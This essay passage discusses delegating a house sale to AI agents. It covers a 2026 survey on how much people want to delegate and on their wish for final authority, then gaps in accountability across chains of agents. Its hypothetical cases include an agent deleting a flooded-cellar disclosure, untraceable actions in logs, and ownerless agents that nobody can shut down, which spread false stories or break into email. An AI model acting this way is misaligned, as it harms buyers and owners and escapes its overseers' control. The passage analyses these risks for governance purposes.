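A house sale usually takes effect between seller and buyer when the seller delivers the deed, even if the deed has not yet been registered. Registration protects the buyer against someone who later claims to have bought the same house. If an agent files the deed a week late, there may be no harm, or the buyer may lose the house. The settlement company should have a person check that the recording number has arrived.

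### What people want to keep

An owner may want to keep more of the sale than the law requires. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would give to an AI system that could do them completely. The survey covered 45 uses in nine areas of life, and each person rated one use from each area. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

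Participants favoured handing over the entire task in only 15% of all answers, and handing over nothing in 16%. Both shares were slightly higher for personal finance, the area closest to a house sale, at 17% and 19%. On a five-point scale, participants trusted AI agents less (3.02) than human workers (3.41) or teams of humans and AI (3.43). People who trusted the AI more also wanted to delegate more, but concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

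In 48% of usable answers about how the AI should work, participants wanted it to carry out the task itself. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to delegate the work while retaining some involvement or final authority. The evidence for final authority is limited, because participants explicitly asked for review, approval or the power to override in only 8.8% of the answers. Others may have taken this for granted, and people who wanted no AI involvement did not get the question. The participants had all used AI before, and 62% viewed it positively, so the general public may be more reluctant.

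People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. The five reasons for requiring a person are meant to protect the people an act affects, so they don't cover this concern, which is about the person delegating. An owner might want to show buyers around the house where she raised her children, even if an AI agent would get a better price. No rule has to require this, but a good agent should ask whether she wants to do it herself.

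### Where accountability still breaks

Long chains of delegation weaken accountability even when every agent stays within its permissions. Suppose the owner tells the selling agent to sell quickly. The selling agent tells the document agent to remove anything that might delay the sale, and another agent deletes the mention of the flooded cellar from the disclosure. No agent exceeded its budget or opened a forbidden file. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. The longer the chain, the further a harmless instruction can drift from its original meaning, so they want agents to question ambiguous requests or refer them to a human.

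The log may not show who started the problem. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third party's tool to obtain sensitive data. The log records B's request but not A's role in starting the task. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain of events, and describes tracing who caused an outcome as a largely unsolved problem. A high score could still mislead, because even if the owner can trace 98 of 100 actions, the other two may be the most serious, such as a deletion and a payment.

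Checking each link does not fully solve this either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B check C's work and send A a signed report, so A needs to check only B. If each report in a chain of five is accurate 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be accurate only about 77% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In the house sale, the supplier could accept that liability up to, say, $500,000 and insure against it. A supplier that refuses would have to ask the owner before engaging anyone.

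Control is also divided between the developer and the user. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the party that runs an agent and can shut it down from the principal, who gives it a mandate and can withdraw it. The owner of the house can cancel the selling agent's authority, but only the supplier can switch the agent off or change its model. If the agent accepts a poor offer the day after the supplier updates the model, the owner can blame the update and the supplier can blame her instructions. AB 316 would stop both of them from blaming the AI, but they could still blame each other.

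A similar division can exist between the agents themselves. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that has nominal authority but cannot see much of a sub-agent's reasoning, while the sub-agent controls the work but lacks the wider context. Better logs would help show which model, instruction and permission produced the offer, but they would not settle who pays while the two companies argue. A law could make the supplier pay first and recover the money from others later, much as Utah's draft would let an injured patient claim the full amount from any party that controls a medical AI.

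Some agents have no one who admits to running them. The owner might die in May while her agent is still negotiating, or the supplier might go bankrupt and leave a copy running on a rented server. An expiry date of 30 June handles the first case fairly well, since the agent's authority ends then even if nobody remembers it. For the second, Ferreira would require every agent to have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down, whether or not it also has a principal.

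That requirement is hard to enforce against someone who downloads a model and runs it anonymously. Banks, notaries and property websites can refuse agents that lack a valid credential from a known person or company, so an unclaimed agent would struggle to sell a house. But refusing credentials doesn't stop an unclaimed agent from spreading false stories about the flooded cellar or breaking into the owner's email, because neither requires anyone's cooperation.
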